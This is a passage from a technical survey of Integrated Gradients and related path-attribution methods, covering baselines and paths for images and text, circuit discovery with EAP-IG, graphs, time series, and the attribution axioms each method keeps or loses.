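One can start the path closer to the input instead of discounting the early part of a long path. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, in *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, motivate this with a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1 and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With a baseline of zeros, IG gives (2.5, 3.5) at the input (1.5, 1.5) and (10, 6) at (4, 4). They call this counter-intuitive because x₁ has three times the weight of x₂ at both inputs. They want the attribution to depend only on the linear piece containing the input, so they look for baselines on that piece.

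This doesn't fully achieve their aim. On a single linear piece, a feature's attribution is its weight times its distance from the baseline, so the ratio is 3 to 1 only if both features are the same distance from their baseline values. With a baseline of (1.1, 1.4) and an input of (1.5, 1.5), the attributions are (1.2, 0.1), a ratio of 12 to 1. IG's attributions also make sense as explanations of the whole rise from zero, which crosses both pieces.

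In a real network, the pieces are too hard to find, so Local Path Integration approximates them:

1. Run the network on the training images and group the images by the similarity of their logits (9 groups for VGG-16 and 7 for ResNet-34).
2. Within each group, pick representative images and weight each by how many images it represents.
3. Find the input's group and compute expected gradients with that group's representatives as baselines.

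The attributions add up to the network's output for the input minus the group's weighted average output. "Local" refers to the network's outputs, not to pixels. With 1,000 classes and 9 groups, images in the same group can look very different, so the points between them can still look like double exposures.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. For ResNet-34, it scored 0.547 on insertion, compared with 0.526 for ordinary expected gradients and 0.489 for IG. On deletion, where lower is better, the scores were 0.257, 0.259 and 0.425, in the same order. The plain gradient at the photograph scored much better on deletion, at 0.175.

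Goh and colleagues stay closer to the input in pixel space. Their method, SmoothTaylor, draws noisy copies z = x + ε of the photograph and averages

(xᵢ − zᵢ) · (∂F/∂xᵢ)(z)

The method takes one gradient at each noisy copy z instead of integrating gradients along the line from z to the photograph x. Each term uses a linear approximation of F near z, so the attributions add up to F(x) minus the average of F(z) only to the extent that the approximation is accurate.

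With noise centred on the input, SmoothTaylor has the same weakness as expected gradients: in a linear model, every attribution averages to zero. For F = x², the average is −2σ² for every x, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. In the limit of many draws, the method therefore measures how the slope changes around the input rather than the slope itself. With a finite number of draws, the linear model's attributions are random values instead of zeros, and their typical size is proportional to the feature's weight. Goh and colleagues rank image regions by absolute attribution, so some of the method's success may come from this randomness.

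A method scored lower, which is better, if the prediction dropped faster as noise replaced its top-ranked regions. On DenseNet-121, IG scored 23.63 with a baseline of zeros and 21.43 when averaged over 20 noise baselines, while SmoothTaylor's best score was 21.13. Averaging IG over noise baselines achieved almost 90% of SmoothTaylor's improvement over IG with a zero baseline, though SmoothTaylor's maps were smoother.

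The amount of noise matters too. At σ = 0.0001 the score was 23.45, hardly better than IG with zeros. Goh and colleagues explain that a ReLU network is made of linear pieces, and very small noise leaves every copy on the same piece with the same gradient. The best scores came from σ between 0.3 and 0.5, about the size of the average normalised pixel value, so the copies are visibly noisy and no longer ordinary photographs. Searching for a separate σ for each photograph lowered the score to 19.55, but the search minimised this same score.

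### Dividing each step's change in output

The plateau is a problem for IG because large contributions cancel there. Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, prevent this by limiting what each step can hand out. They split every step along the path into a part that follows the gradient and a part at right angles to it. For a short step, the second part doesn't change the output, so they regard its contributions as noise and drop them. With d for the change in output over a step and g for the gradient at its start, feature i gets

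d · gᵢ² / Σₖ gₖ²

The shares add up to 1, so each step distributes exactly its own change in output, and completeness holds. A step on the plateau distributes almost nothing. IDGI works with any path, including those of Guided IG and Blur IG.

IDGI's formula omits the distance a feature moves, which lets black pixels receive credit with a black baseline but also gives credit to features that never changed. For F = x₁ + x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 0), IG gives (1, 0) and IDGI gives (1/2, 1/2). Squaring the gradients also removes their signs. For F = x₁ − x₂ between (0, 0) and (2, 1), IG gives (2, −1), while IDGI gives (1/2, 1/2), even though the increase in x₂ lowered the output. IDGI also violates linearity, as the IDGI paper acknowledges.

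Singhi and Kumari (2024), in *Strengthening Interpretability*, repeated the experiments with ten ImageNet classifiers and mostly confirmed that IDGI improves the methods it modifies, with exceptions for some networks. They varied the number of steps from 8 to 128 and found IDGI more sensitive to this number than the original methods. The usual completeness check can't detect that there are too few steps, because IDGI's attributions add up correctly even with 8.

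Entropy-Regularized IG changes the shares to

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σₖ exp(gₖ²/τ)

where the temperature τ controls how evenly the method spreads the credit. The shares still add up to 1, so completeness holds. They are the most even shares (those with the highest entropy) that still give sensitive features a required amount of weight. But no share is ever zero. For F = x₁ with a second feature that the model ignores, the recommended τ = 3 gives 42% of the credit to the ignored feature, which violates the dummy axiom.

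The paper tests the methods on eleven networks, six of them with ImageNet photographs. These are the ImageNet results for ResNet-101:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Overlap with the object (higher is better) | Relative change under small perturbations (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.395 | 0.388 | 0.078 | 30.3 |
| IDGI | 0.492 | 0.321 | 0.021 | 18.7 |
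| Entropy-Regularized IG | 0.489 | 0.327 | 0.162 | 1.1 |

On all six ImageNet networks, IDGI beat IG on insertion and deletion, but its attributions overlapped less with the marked objects, probably because squaring concentrates the credit on a few pixels. Entropy-Regularized IG beat the best rival by an average of only 0.44% in the ranking-based tests.

The paper's main result is that its maps are on average about 47 times as stable as those of the next-best method across ImageNet and a set of pet photographs, and about 55 times as stable on ImageNet alone. Two of the three stability measures use the absolute change in the attributions, which shrinks when a method spreads the same total over more pixels. The third divides the change by the size of the map, and on that measure the advantage on ImageNet is between 1.4 and 12.7 times, depending on the network. Even this may overstate the method's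 advantage, because a map that gave every pixel an equal share would be extremely stable but explain nothing, and raising τ moves the attributions towards that map.

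## What changes for text and for a model's internal activations?

Most of the methods so far need an input that can change gradually, as a pixel's brightness can but a word can't. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers that can change gradually. IG therefore follows a path from the baseline's embeddings to the text's embeddings, and a token's attribution is the sum of the attributions of the numbers in its embedding.

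A point between two embeddings generally matches no word. The language model BERT, for example, has about 30,000 tokens, far too few to fill the 768-dimensional space of its standard embeddings. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) measures this problem with the word-approximation error, the average distance from the points on a path to the nearest token. On sentences from film reviews, IG's error was 0.30 for BERT, 0.34 for DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and 0.67 for RoBERTa, a related model.

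### What can stand for a missing word?

Text has four common baselines:

- The zero baseline fills every embedding with zeros.
- The padding baseline uses the token that fills up short texts to a common length. Models normally ignore this token, so they learn little about what it means.
- The mask baseline uses the token that hides words during some kinds of training.
- The mean baseline uses the average of all the embeddings in the vocabulary, which generally corresponds to no token.

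BERT and its relatives learn by predicting masked words, so they treat a mask as an unknown word in that position. Models like GPT learn by predicting the next token and never see a mask in training, so they don't learn how to interpret one. Fine-tuning a BERT model on complete sentences may also weaken what it learned about masks. Masking a word also leaves its context in place. If we mask "hideous" in "a hideous, confusing spectacle", the model can still guess that the missing word is unkind.

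Enguehard (2023, *Sequential Integrated Gradients*) argues for the mask because an untrained padding embedding could happen to be close to a real word. The experiments covered BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa on three sets of film reviews. One measure, comprehensiveness, is the drop in the predicted probability after removing the 20% of words with the highest attributions. Switching IG from padding to masks raised comprehensiveness by 47% to 187% in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

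*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* came to a different conclusion. In it, Aghababaei and colleagues explained a RoBERTa model that scores how strongly a text expresses agency, meaning the pursuit of goals. They compared all four baselines on tweets about COVID-19, film reviews, stories about verbal abuse and very short tweets, using 300 steps. Masks consistently gave the worst comprehensiveness. They also did worst on sufficiency, which measures how much the model's output changes when only the top words remain. The gap was small but statistically significant, and the other three baselines performed about equally well.

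Masks had the smallest completeness error, with zeros close behind, but Aghababaei and colleagues chose zeros, partly because the model's output at that baseline was closest to zero for most text lengths. The two studies differ in task, training and scoring, and neither establishes why they disagree. A mask is therefore a reasonable baseline to try for models trained with masks, but its advantage needs checking for each model.

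### A language model trained to read masks

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, train their model with the baseline they later use to explain it. Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters, learns to restore texts in which a random share of the tokens, from none to all, has been replaced by masks. A mask therefore becomes a learned signal for "no information at this position". To explain an output, the researchers run IG from the mask's embedding to the embedding of each actual token.

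They claim that this path consists of states the model was trained on. The training supports this only for the two ends of the path. Each position in a training text holds either a whole token or a whole mask, never a blended embedding that is 40% mask and 60% "frost". Their definition of a valid intervention requires that the model was trained on, or explicitly regularised for, the altered inputs, and the blends don't obviously meet this requirement.

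The path may also be unnecessary. Madsen and colleagues' formula gives each token its own path but doesn't specify whether the other tokens stay fixed. If the others stay fixed, completeness makes the token's attribution equal to the change in output when that token alone goes from mask to word. Two runs of the model are enough to compute this change exactly, and both use the kind of input that occurs in training. Their paper also defines input attribution this way earlier on. If all tokens move together, the result is ordinary IG, and the blends of mask and word along the path affect the attributions.

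The paper's four interpretability metrics test a separate part of Steerling-8B that expresses predictions in terms of human-readable concepts, and none of them measures whether the token attributions are accurate. The case for the mask baseline here rests on how the model was trained. This is a good reason to prefer it to zeros or padding, but its effect on accuracy has not yet been measured.

### Paths that pass near real words

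Discretized IG keeps the baseline and changes the path. Sanyal and Ren build it backwards, from the input word to the baseline, in m steps:

1. Start with the input word as the current word.
2. Choose an anchor from the current word's nearest neighbours in the vocabulary.
3. Keep every number in the anchor's embedding that lies between the current word's value and the baseline's. Replace each of the others with the current word's value, moved 1/m of the way to the baseline.
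4. Add the result to the path, make the anchor the current word, and repeat from step 2.
5. Multiply the gradient at each point by the change to the next point, and add up the products.

For example, suppose the current word is at (1, 1), the baseline is at (0, 0) and m = 10. If the anchor is at (0.7, 1.2), its first number is in range and its second is not, so the next point is (0.7, 0.9). One version of the method picks the neighbour that needs the smallest correction, and another picks the one with the most numbers already in range.

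The second version lowered the word-approximation error on short reviews by 34% to 43%, so its points lie nearer to real words but still not on them. Sanyal and Ren included the correction in step 3 because they believed the sum in step 5 requires every number to move steadily towards the baseline, but Enguehard points out that it doesn't. Completeness also holds for paths that double back, as the first section showed. A path could therefore visit real tokens exactly, although the jumps between them would still need intermediate points for an accurate sum.

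With a padding baseline, Discretized IG beat IG in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. It's less clear that the improvement came from staying near related words. When Sanyal and Ren picked anchors at random from the whole vocabulary, DistilBERT kept about 90% of the improvement over IG on one set of long reviews. Across the nine combinations, the correlation between word-approximation error and explanation quality averaged only 0.32.

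Adding steps, the usual remedy for a completeness error, also fails here. It makes the path pass through more words instead of sampling the same path more finely, and the error grew. Sanyal and Ren instead insert midpoints between neighbouring points. Three rounds of this cut the error from 4.9% to 1.9%, but the explanations scored slightly worse.

*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) starts from evenly spaced points on the straight line. It finds the nearest word to each point and adjusts that word's embedding so that each coordinate changes in only one direction along the path. This spreads the points along the whole path, whereas stepping from one neighbouring word to the next can leave a large final jump to the baseline.

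Both methods treat each word separately. Halfway along the path, every position in a sentence may be close to some real word while the sentence as a whole is nonsense. Sanyal and Ren acknowledge that their method doesn't strongly enforce meaningful sentences.

### Changing one word at a time

Sequential IG addresses this by leaving the rest of the sentence alone. For each word, Enguehard replaces only that word with a mask and runs IG from the altered sentence to the original one. With x̄ⁱ for the sentence in which word i is masked, the attribution of number j in word i's embedding is

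SIGᵢⱼ = (xᵢⱼ − x̄ᵢⱼ) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂xᵢⱼ)(x̄ⁱ + t(x − x̄ⁱ)) dt

Summing over j gives the word's attribution, which Enguehard then rescales by the same factor for every word. These are the comprehensiveness results for a set of short film reviews, where higher is better:

| Method and baseline | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG, padding | 0.251 | 0.227 | 0.235 |
| Discretized IG, padding | 0.310 | 0.249 | 0.292 |
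| Sequential IG, padding | 0.466 | 0.398 | 0.393 |
| IG, mask | 0.445 | 0.405 | 0.345 |
| Discretized IG, mask | 0.384 | 0.263 | 0.287 |
| Sequential IG, mask | 0.473 | 0.440 | 0.392 |

Discretized IG's advantage over IG depends on the baseline. It beat IG on comprehensiveness in all nine combinations with a padding baseline but lost in all nine with a mask baseline. As with blurred baselines for images, changing the baseline alone helped IG more than switching to Discretized IG's path did. Sequential IG with masks beat IG with masks in seven of the nine combinations.

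Enguehard concludes that keeping the interpolated sentences close in meaning to the original is key to a good explanation. But the intermediate sentences have no effect on a word's total attribution. Because only one word moves, completeness gives

Σⱼ SIGᵢⱼ = F(x) − F(x̄ⁱ)

This is the change in output when we mask word i, the same quantity as in the Steerling example. Any path between the original sentence and the masked one gives the same total. For a 25-word sentence, 26 runs of the model produce every score exactly, while Sequential IG with 50 steps approximates them with 1,250 gradients. Sequential IG took about five days to explain 2,000 long reviews with the larger models.

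Masking words one at a time also has a known weakness with interactions. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are 1 when two words are present and 0 when they are masked:

- For "not bad", let F = x₁x₂, so the praise needs both words. Masking either one lowers the output from 1 to 0. Each word gets an attribution of 1, which adds up to 2, although masking both words lowers the output by only 1.
- For "superb, brilliant", let F = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, so either word is enough. Masking one changes nothing, and both words get 0.

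IG from a fully masked sentence gives each word an attribution of 1/2 in both cases. Enguehard acknowledges that Sequential IG's attributions generally don't add up to the total change in output.

The link to masking may also explain some of the test results. Comprehensiveness measures the effect of removing the top-ranked words, and Sequential IG ranks words by the effect of removing each one alone, so its ranking is close to optimal when the test removes a single word. In the agency study, Aghababaei and colleagues found that Sequential IG improved on IG only in comprehensiveness, and only for texts of up to 10 tokens, where removing 20% means removing one or two. It also took about ten times as long as IG (4.7 seconds per text against 0.45), so they chose IG.

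### Larger language models

Barkan, Elisha and colleagues (2024), in *Improving LLM Attributions with Randomized Path-Integration*, tested five language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, which are much larger than BERT and its relatives. Their path starts from a random baseline and runs through the model's attention scores, which set how much each token draws on the others. They repeat this with new baselines to produce a set of candidate maps, and pick the map that does best on the metric in use.

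They report better results than the latest competing methods on four datasets and five metrics. But choosing the best of several candidates on a metric raises the score on that metric even if the candidates differ only by chance. A fair comparison would run IG with the same number of random baselines and select the best one in the same way.

*Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2025) used attributions from GPT-2, Llama 2 and Phi-2 to predict the brain activity of people listening to stories. IG's attributions predicted it significantly less well than those from two methods that compute the gradient only at the input. IG could still explain the models at least as accurately, because a model may rely on words differently than people do.

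*ICE* (2026) evaluates attention and gradient methods on seven newer language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. An attribution can appear more or less faithful depending on how the test removes words. A mask-based result for BERT is therefore weak evidence about a model like Llama, where a test has to remove words in some other way.

### Finding circuits inside a model

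Researchers also use path attribution on a model's internal parts to look for circuits, small sets of components and connections that carry out a particular task. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". To find the parts responsible, researchers need a second prompt as the baseline, such as "The capital of Italy is". They call the first prompt clean and the second corrupted.

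To test a component's effect directly, researchers use activation patching. They run the model on the clean prompt, replace the component's activation (its numerical output) with its value from the corrupted prompt, and record how much the answer changes. Testing every connection this way requires a separate run for each, and even a small model has tens of thousands of connections.

Edge attribution patching, from *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), estimates all these effects from one gradient. For a connection from component u to component v, the estimate is

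(a′ᵤ − aᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

where aᵤ and a′ᵤ are u's activations on the clean and corrupted prompts, and ∇ᵥL is the gradient of the chosen output measure with respect to v's input on the clean prompt. The paper checked one outlying connection by moving its activation gradually towards the corrupted value. The effect followed a curve that flattened out, so the gradient at the start overestimated it.

Saturation at the clean prompt can also make the estimate too small. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduces EAP-IG, which combines edge attribution patching with IG to avoid this. EAP-IG runs the model on several blends of the two prompts' token embeddings and replaces ∇ᵥL with the average gradient across them. Five blends are common.

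Some output measures require the average. Researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's predicted probabilities have moved from those for the clean prompt. At the clean prompt, this divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero for every connection. A single gradient there can't rank the connections, but the gradients at the blends are generally non-zero. In the experiments in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, EAP-IG's circuits were more faithful than those from the single gradient, meaning that the model's behaviour on the task changed less when everything outside the circuit was patched.

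EAP-IG still isn't an exact path integral. A straight line between the prompts' embeddings makes a hidden activation follow a curve, but the formula multiplies its total change by an average gradient, as latent IG does for decoded images. Suppose an embedding z is 0 for the corrupted prompt and 1 for the clean one, a component computes a = z², and the output is L = a². Patching the component lowers the output by 1. The estimates are:

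| Method | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Single gradient at the clean prompt | −2 |
| EAP-IG, blending embeddings | −0.67 |
| Straight line between the two activations | −1 |

The last method is exact because its path changes only the activation in question. But it needs a separate path for each component, so it no longer takes less computation than activation patching. Moving a whole layer's activations together takes less. The attributions then add up to the effect of patching the whole layer, but each component's share depends on the path. Conductance, which Rahimi and colleagues use to compare layers, blends the inputs but multiplies each gradient by the activation's actual change at that step, so the total is correct.

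Descriptions of EAP-IG differ on where the blending happens. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) and *Beyond Patching* (2026) blend the token embeddings, as in the original method. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) and *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) describe a path between the activations themselves. As the example shows, the two approaches can give different scores, so the method's name alone isn't enough to reproduce a paper's results.

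Sparse feature circuits apply the same idea to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few learned features. These features are smaller units than whole components and are often easier to interpret. IG then runs between the features' values on the two prompts.

A corrupted prompt has clear advantages over a zero baseline. It's real text, and most of its tokens match the clean prompt, so only a few positions ever hold a blend. But it has to line up with the clean prompt token by token, which *Beyond Patching* notes is a requirement of both the single-gradient method and EAP-IG. Many prompts, such as open-ended questions, have no obvious counterpart.

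The choice of counterpart also determines what the circuit explains. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, holds that the corrupted prompt largely defines the task. For multiple-choice questions, it includes corrupted prompts that change the answer letters and others that change the order of the answers. Changing the letters gives credit to the parts of the model that handle letters, and little or none to parts that behave the same way on both prompts. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the benchmark evaluates a circuit by setting the components outside it to their values from a counterfactual prompt and checking that the predictions barely change.

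### Are blended activations realistic?

Patching inserts an activation from one prompt into the model's computation on another, and the combination may never occur naturally. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score responses, cites *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) for the finding that patching can move activations away from their normal region. When this happens, some large effects come from circuits that the model never uses on ordinary inputs.

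The library tries to detect such cases. It records each component's activations on normal inputs and computes their mean μ and covariance Σ. A patched activation a then has the distance

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

from the mean, and the library flags it if D exceeds 2. This threshold seems far too low for large components. If activations follow a Gaussian distribution with 768 dimensions, a typical normal activation has a D of about 28, so the formula as published would flag nearly all of them.

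To work for blends, the check would also have to flag distances that are too small, as with the midpoints in 10,000 dimensions. The midpoint between two independent normal activations has a D of about 20, which is closer to the mean than either activation, so raising the threshold wouldn't help.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports more reassuring results for the language model Gemma 3. Its experiments altered activations by patching, adding noise, and steering, which pushes activations in a chosen direction. The altered activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals, where 1 means the same direction, and their lengths stayed within about 10% of the originals'. The paper concludes that both measures were well within the natural range.

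However, these measures may miss unusual activations. Unaltered activations from different trials had a similarity of at least 0.997 in 95% of cases, probably because they share a large common component. The midpoint between two equally long activations with that similarity is less than 0.1% shorter than either, so it would pass both checks even if the model never produces anything like it.

Neither study tests the blends that IG uses, so the evidence on patching doesn't settle whether those blends are realistic. EAP-IG's blends also differ from patched activations because the model computes all of its later activations from the same blended prompt. These activations are consistent with one another, but the blended prompt doesn't correspond to any actual text.

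### Graphs and time series

Interpolation has similar problems in other structured data, such as graphs. Simpson and colleagues' graph-based IG avoids them by following links from one real node to the next. At each step, it multiplies the change in node features by the gradient at the current node. If there are several equally short routes between two nodes, the method adds up the attributions from all of them.

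Completeness holds for each route separately, so with three routes the attributions sum to three times the change in output. The published formula divides each route's sum by the route's length, but the completeness proof omits this division. Long links also introduce error because only one gradient is computed for each.

Simpson and colleagues measured how much the prediction dropped after setting the features of the highest-ranked nodes to zero. Their method beat IG with each of three baselines on two of three citation networks, and IG from a noisy copy of the input did slightly better on the third. Zeroing those features for the nodes that IG ranked highest with a zero baseline made the model more confident on average, so that baseline was a particularly poor choice there.

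In time series, the problem is often that events occur at different times. If two heart recordings have beats at different moments, their average has twice as many beats at half the height. Fading a recording to zero keeps the rhythm but produces a heartbeat that may be too weak to occur in any patient. Enguehard suggests that Sequential IG could work for any sequential data. For a heart recording, this would mean replacing one short stretch at a time, ideally with the same part of the beat from a similar recording, and leaving the rest as recorded. The attribution of each stretch would again equal the effect of replacing it, so two runs of the model would be enough to compute it, and neither would use a half-faded heartbeat.

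## What does a realistic path guarantee, and what does it not?

If a path stays on realistic inputs, the model's behavior far from those inputs doesn't affect the attributions. But the gradient at a realistic input also includes the model's response to unrealistic changes to that input, and no choice of path removes that part.

### Two additions that leave every real prediction unchanged

Suppose again that all real data lie on the unit circle. Let the baseline be (0, 1), the input (1, 0), and the model F = x₁, which ignores x₂. The output rises from 0 to 1, and every path gives attributions of (1, 0).

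Write r² for x₁² + x₂², which equals 1 for all real data, and add c(r² − 1)² to the model, where c is any constant. As in the earlier circle example, the added term and its gradient, 4c(r² − 1) · (x₁, x₂), are zero for all real data, so the arc from baseline to input still gives (1, 0). On the straight line, x₁ = t and x₂ = 1 − t, so r² − 1 = −2t(1 − t). The added term therefore changes x₁'s attribution by

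∫₀¹ 4c · (−2t(1 − t)) · t dt = −8c · ∫₀¹ t²(1 − t) dt = −2c/3

and x₂'s by 2c/3. IG gives (1 − 2c/3, 2c/3), which is (−1, 2) for c = 3. Here the realistic path helps.

Adding c(r² − 1) instead, without the square, also leaves predictions for real data unchanged, but the term's gradient, 2c(x₁, x₂), points directly away from the data and isn't zero on the circle. The term is a sum of separate functions of x₁ and x₂, so every path gives it the same credit: c for x₁, whose square rises from 0 to 1, and −c for x₂. The straight line and the arc both give (1 + c, −c), or (4, −3) for c = 3.

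For any pair of attributions that add up to 1, we can choose a c that produces them. So for every such pair, there is a model that agrees with F on all real data and receives those attributions on the realistic path.

The same thing happens on any path within a data manifold. The part of the gradient perpendicular to the manifold doesn't affect how the output changes along the path, so its contributions sum to zero over the features. The individual contributions can still be nonzero, which shifts credit from one feature to another. A realistic path therefore guarantees equal attributions for two models only if their outputs and full gradients agree along it. Training leaves the perpendicular part largely undetermined, which also makes it possible to manipulate explanations deliberately.

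The guarantee is stronger for groups of features. If some features depend on each other in the data but not on the rest, these shifts stay within the group and don't change its total attribution. On the circle, x₁ and x₂ form one group, and its total is 1 for every c. In the biased bank example, the auditor relied on this when adding up the attributions for income and tax. The guarantee is less useful for photographs, where almost all pixels depend on one another and the only group it covers may be the whole image.

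### Removing the part that points away from the data

One remedy is to project the gradient onto the data manifold before multiplying it by the step along the path. For F = x₁ on the circle, the projected gradient is (x₂², −x₁x₂), and integrating it along the arc gives (2/3, 1/3). The model above gets these attributions for every value of c. Completeness still holds because the discarded part of the gradient added nothing to the total.

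But F ignores x₂, so giving x₂ a third of the credit violates the dummy axiom. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the attribution is for. On this arc, x₂ determines x₁, so x₂ carries information about the output even though the model never uses it.

### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers who work on Shapley values have had the same dispute. Adding features one at a time, as the Shapley value does, requires deciding what the model's output is when only the features in a set S are known. There are two common answers:

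- The interventional value draws the unknown features without regard to the known ones: v(S) = E[F(x_S, X_rest)].
- The conditional value draws them from the cases that match what is known: v(S) = E[F(X) | X_S = x_S].

The interventional and conditional versions give different results when features depend on each other. Let F = x₁, let x₂ always be an exact copy of x₁, and let both average zero. At the input (1, 1), the interventional version gives (1, 0), because fixing x₂ while drawing x₁ at random leaves the expected output at 0. In the conditional version, x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1, so whichever feature is learned first raises the expected output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Each feature therefore gets 1/2.

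Janzing and colleagues, and Sundararajan and Najmi, objected that conditional values can credit features the model doesn't use. Frye and colleagues objected that interventional values require running the model on impossible inputs. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues describe both objections and argue that neither version is right in general. They recommend interventional values for explaining a particular model and conditional values for using a model to learn about the world.

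Their examples use linear models, for which the interventional value of feature i is its weight times its distance from the mean, the same as IG with a mean baseline. One model predicted five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using survey data on 25,535 people. Body mass index was not an input, so its interventional value was zero, but its conditional value was not. A nonzero conditional value can help detect bias, because a model that never sees a sensitive feature may still depend on it through correlated ones.

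A second example used a model trained to predict loan defaults. Each applicant could reset up to ten features to their averages, in order of Shapley value. Following the interventional order lowered the predicted risk much more. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional value is exactly the effect of resetting it to its average. The example also assumes that applicants can change one feature without affecting the others.

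The third example supports conditional values. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, using real gene measurements from leukaemia patients. They fitted a Lasso model, which tends to use only a few genes from each correlated group. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional values did. But when a model was trained to spread its weights over correlated genes, the interventional values also spread credit over those genes, so changing the model is an alternative to changing the explanation.

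A path method assigns zero attribution to x₂, the copy of x₁, on any path, even one that follows the data exactly, because ∂F/∂x₂ is zero everywhere. A partial derivative describes the effect of changing one feature while the others stay fixed, and changing x₁ without changing x₂ produces an input unlike the data. An ordinary gradient on a realistic path is therefore still true to the model in this sense.

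Projecting the gradient gives attributions of (1/2, 1/2) for the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the same as the conditional Shapley values. This agreement depends on the units. If x₂ records the same quantity at twice the scale, so that the input is (1, 2), the conditional Shapley values are still (1/2, 1/2), but the projected attributions are (1/5, 4/5). Most of the credit then goes to the feature the model doesn't use. Someone who wants attributions that are true to the data would need to justify the units as well as the estimate of the manifold.

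### Which axioms survive

The alternatives to IG keep different axioms. In the table, a fixed curved path, such as one decoded from latent space, depends only on the endpoints and the data. A steered path, such as Guided IG's, also depends on the model being explained. The last column covers methods that keep the straight line but weight its parts, such as Path-Sampled IG and Integrated Decision Gradients. The first two columns apply only if the method multiplies each gradient by the actual step along the path, which some published formulas don't do.

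| Axiom | Fixed curved path | Steered path | Weighted straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Kept | Kept | Generally lost |
| Linearity | Kept | Lost | Kept only if the weights don't depend on the model |
| Dummy | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Implementation invariance | Kept | Kept for Guided IG, lost for IG² | Kept |
| Sensitivity | Kept if no feature doubles back | Kept if no feature doubles back | Can fail |
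| Symmetry | Kept only if the path moves the two features in step | Depends on the steering rule | Kept |
| Affine scale invariance | Usually lost | Usually lost | Kept |

IG² loses implementation invariance because its path depends on the network's internal representation, which can differ between two networks that compute the same function. Guided IG depends on the features' units because rescaling a feature changes the size of its gradient, and so the order in which the path moves features.

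Lundstrom and colleagues point out that completeness implies sensitivity on monotone paths but not on others. For example, let F = −x₁ + (4/π)x₁x₂, and take the path along the upper half of the unit circle from (1, 0) to (−1, 0). The output rises from −1 to 1, but the attributions are (0, 2), so x₁ gets zero attribution even though it is the only feature that differs between the endpoints. This can happen even when every point on the path is real data.

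Guided IG violates linearity because its path depends on the function being explained. It moves the feature with the smaller gradient first, so from (0, 0) to (1, 1) it gives attributions of (3, 0) for x₁x₂ + 2x₁ and (0, 3) for x₁x₂ + 2x₂. Under linearity, the first result would require attributions of (1, 0) for x₁x₂, but the second would require (0, 1).

Weighting the points along a path can violate sensitivity even with a single feature. Let F(x) = 4x − 3x², with baseline 0 and input 1. The output rises from 0 to 1, but its average along the line from baseline to input is also 1, so Path-Sampled IG with uniform sampling gives x an attribution of zero.

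Whether losing an axiom matters depends on whether the axiom is desirable. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider completeness and dummy too restrictive and keep only linearity. They prove that when the model is nearly linear, any method with all three properties stays close to the gradient times the change from the baseline. Their proof also assumes that models with nearly equal outputs everywhere get nearly equal attributions. IG doesn't meet this condition, so the result doesn't cover it. The small sine wave in an earlier section changed the output by at most 0.01 but each attribution by 10, and a faster wave would change the attributions more.

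Their own framework builds attributions from functions that are 1 inside a box and 0 outside. In its simplest version, a feature's attribution is the model's average output with that feature fixed at its actual value and the others varied over all possible values. For F = x₁ on the unit square, the attributions at (1, 1) are (1, 1/2), so x₂ gets 1/2 even though F ignores it. The averages also weight all values equally, whether or not they are realistic.

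### Completeness against weak dependence

A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, each covering one region of the input space. An attribution method has weak dependence if its result depends only on which region the input lies in. The idea is that explanations within a region should agree because the network applies the same weights throughout it. Akhtar and Jalwana (2023), in *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution*, cite a proof by Srinivas and Fleuret that no method can satisfy both completeness and weak dependence in general.

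The conflict appears even for F = 2x. With a baseline of 0, completeness requires attributions of 2 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2, although both inputs lie in the same region. Relaxing weak dependence to cover only the credit per unit of change, which is 2 in both cases, resolves the conflict here but not when the path crosses into another region. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) from the first section is flat beyond x = 1, so completeness gives x an attribution of 1 at both x = 2 and x = 4. The credit per unit is then 1/2 and 1/4, respectively. Every complete path method has this problem, however realistic its path.

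Akhtar and Jalwana propose choosing a baseline in the same region as the input, as Local Path Integration also aimed to do, and claim that path methods then satisfy both properties. The claim is true for the credit per unit of change, but such a baseline also brings back the problem that IG was designed to solve. For an input of x = 2, a baseline of 1.5 lies on the same flat stretch, so x gets an attribution of zero, just as it does from the plain gradient.

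Finding such a baseline in a real network means searching for an image that gives almost the same outputs as the input while every pixel differs by at least a set amount. By completeness, the attributions then sum to almost zero. They can still show which features push the output up or down locally, but they no longer explain why the score is high.

### The impossibility theorem

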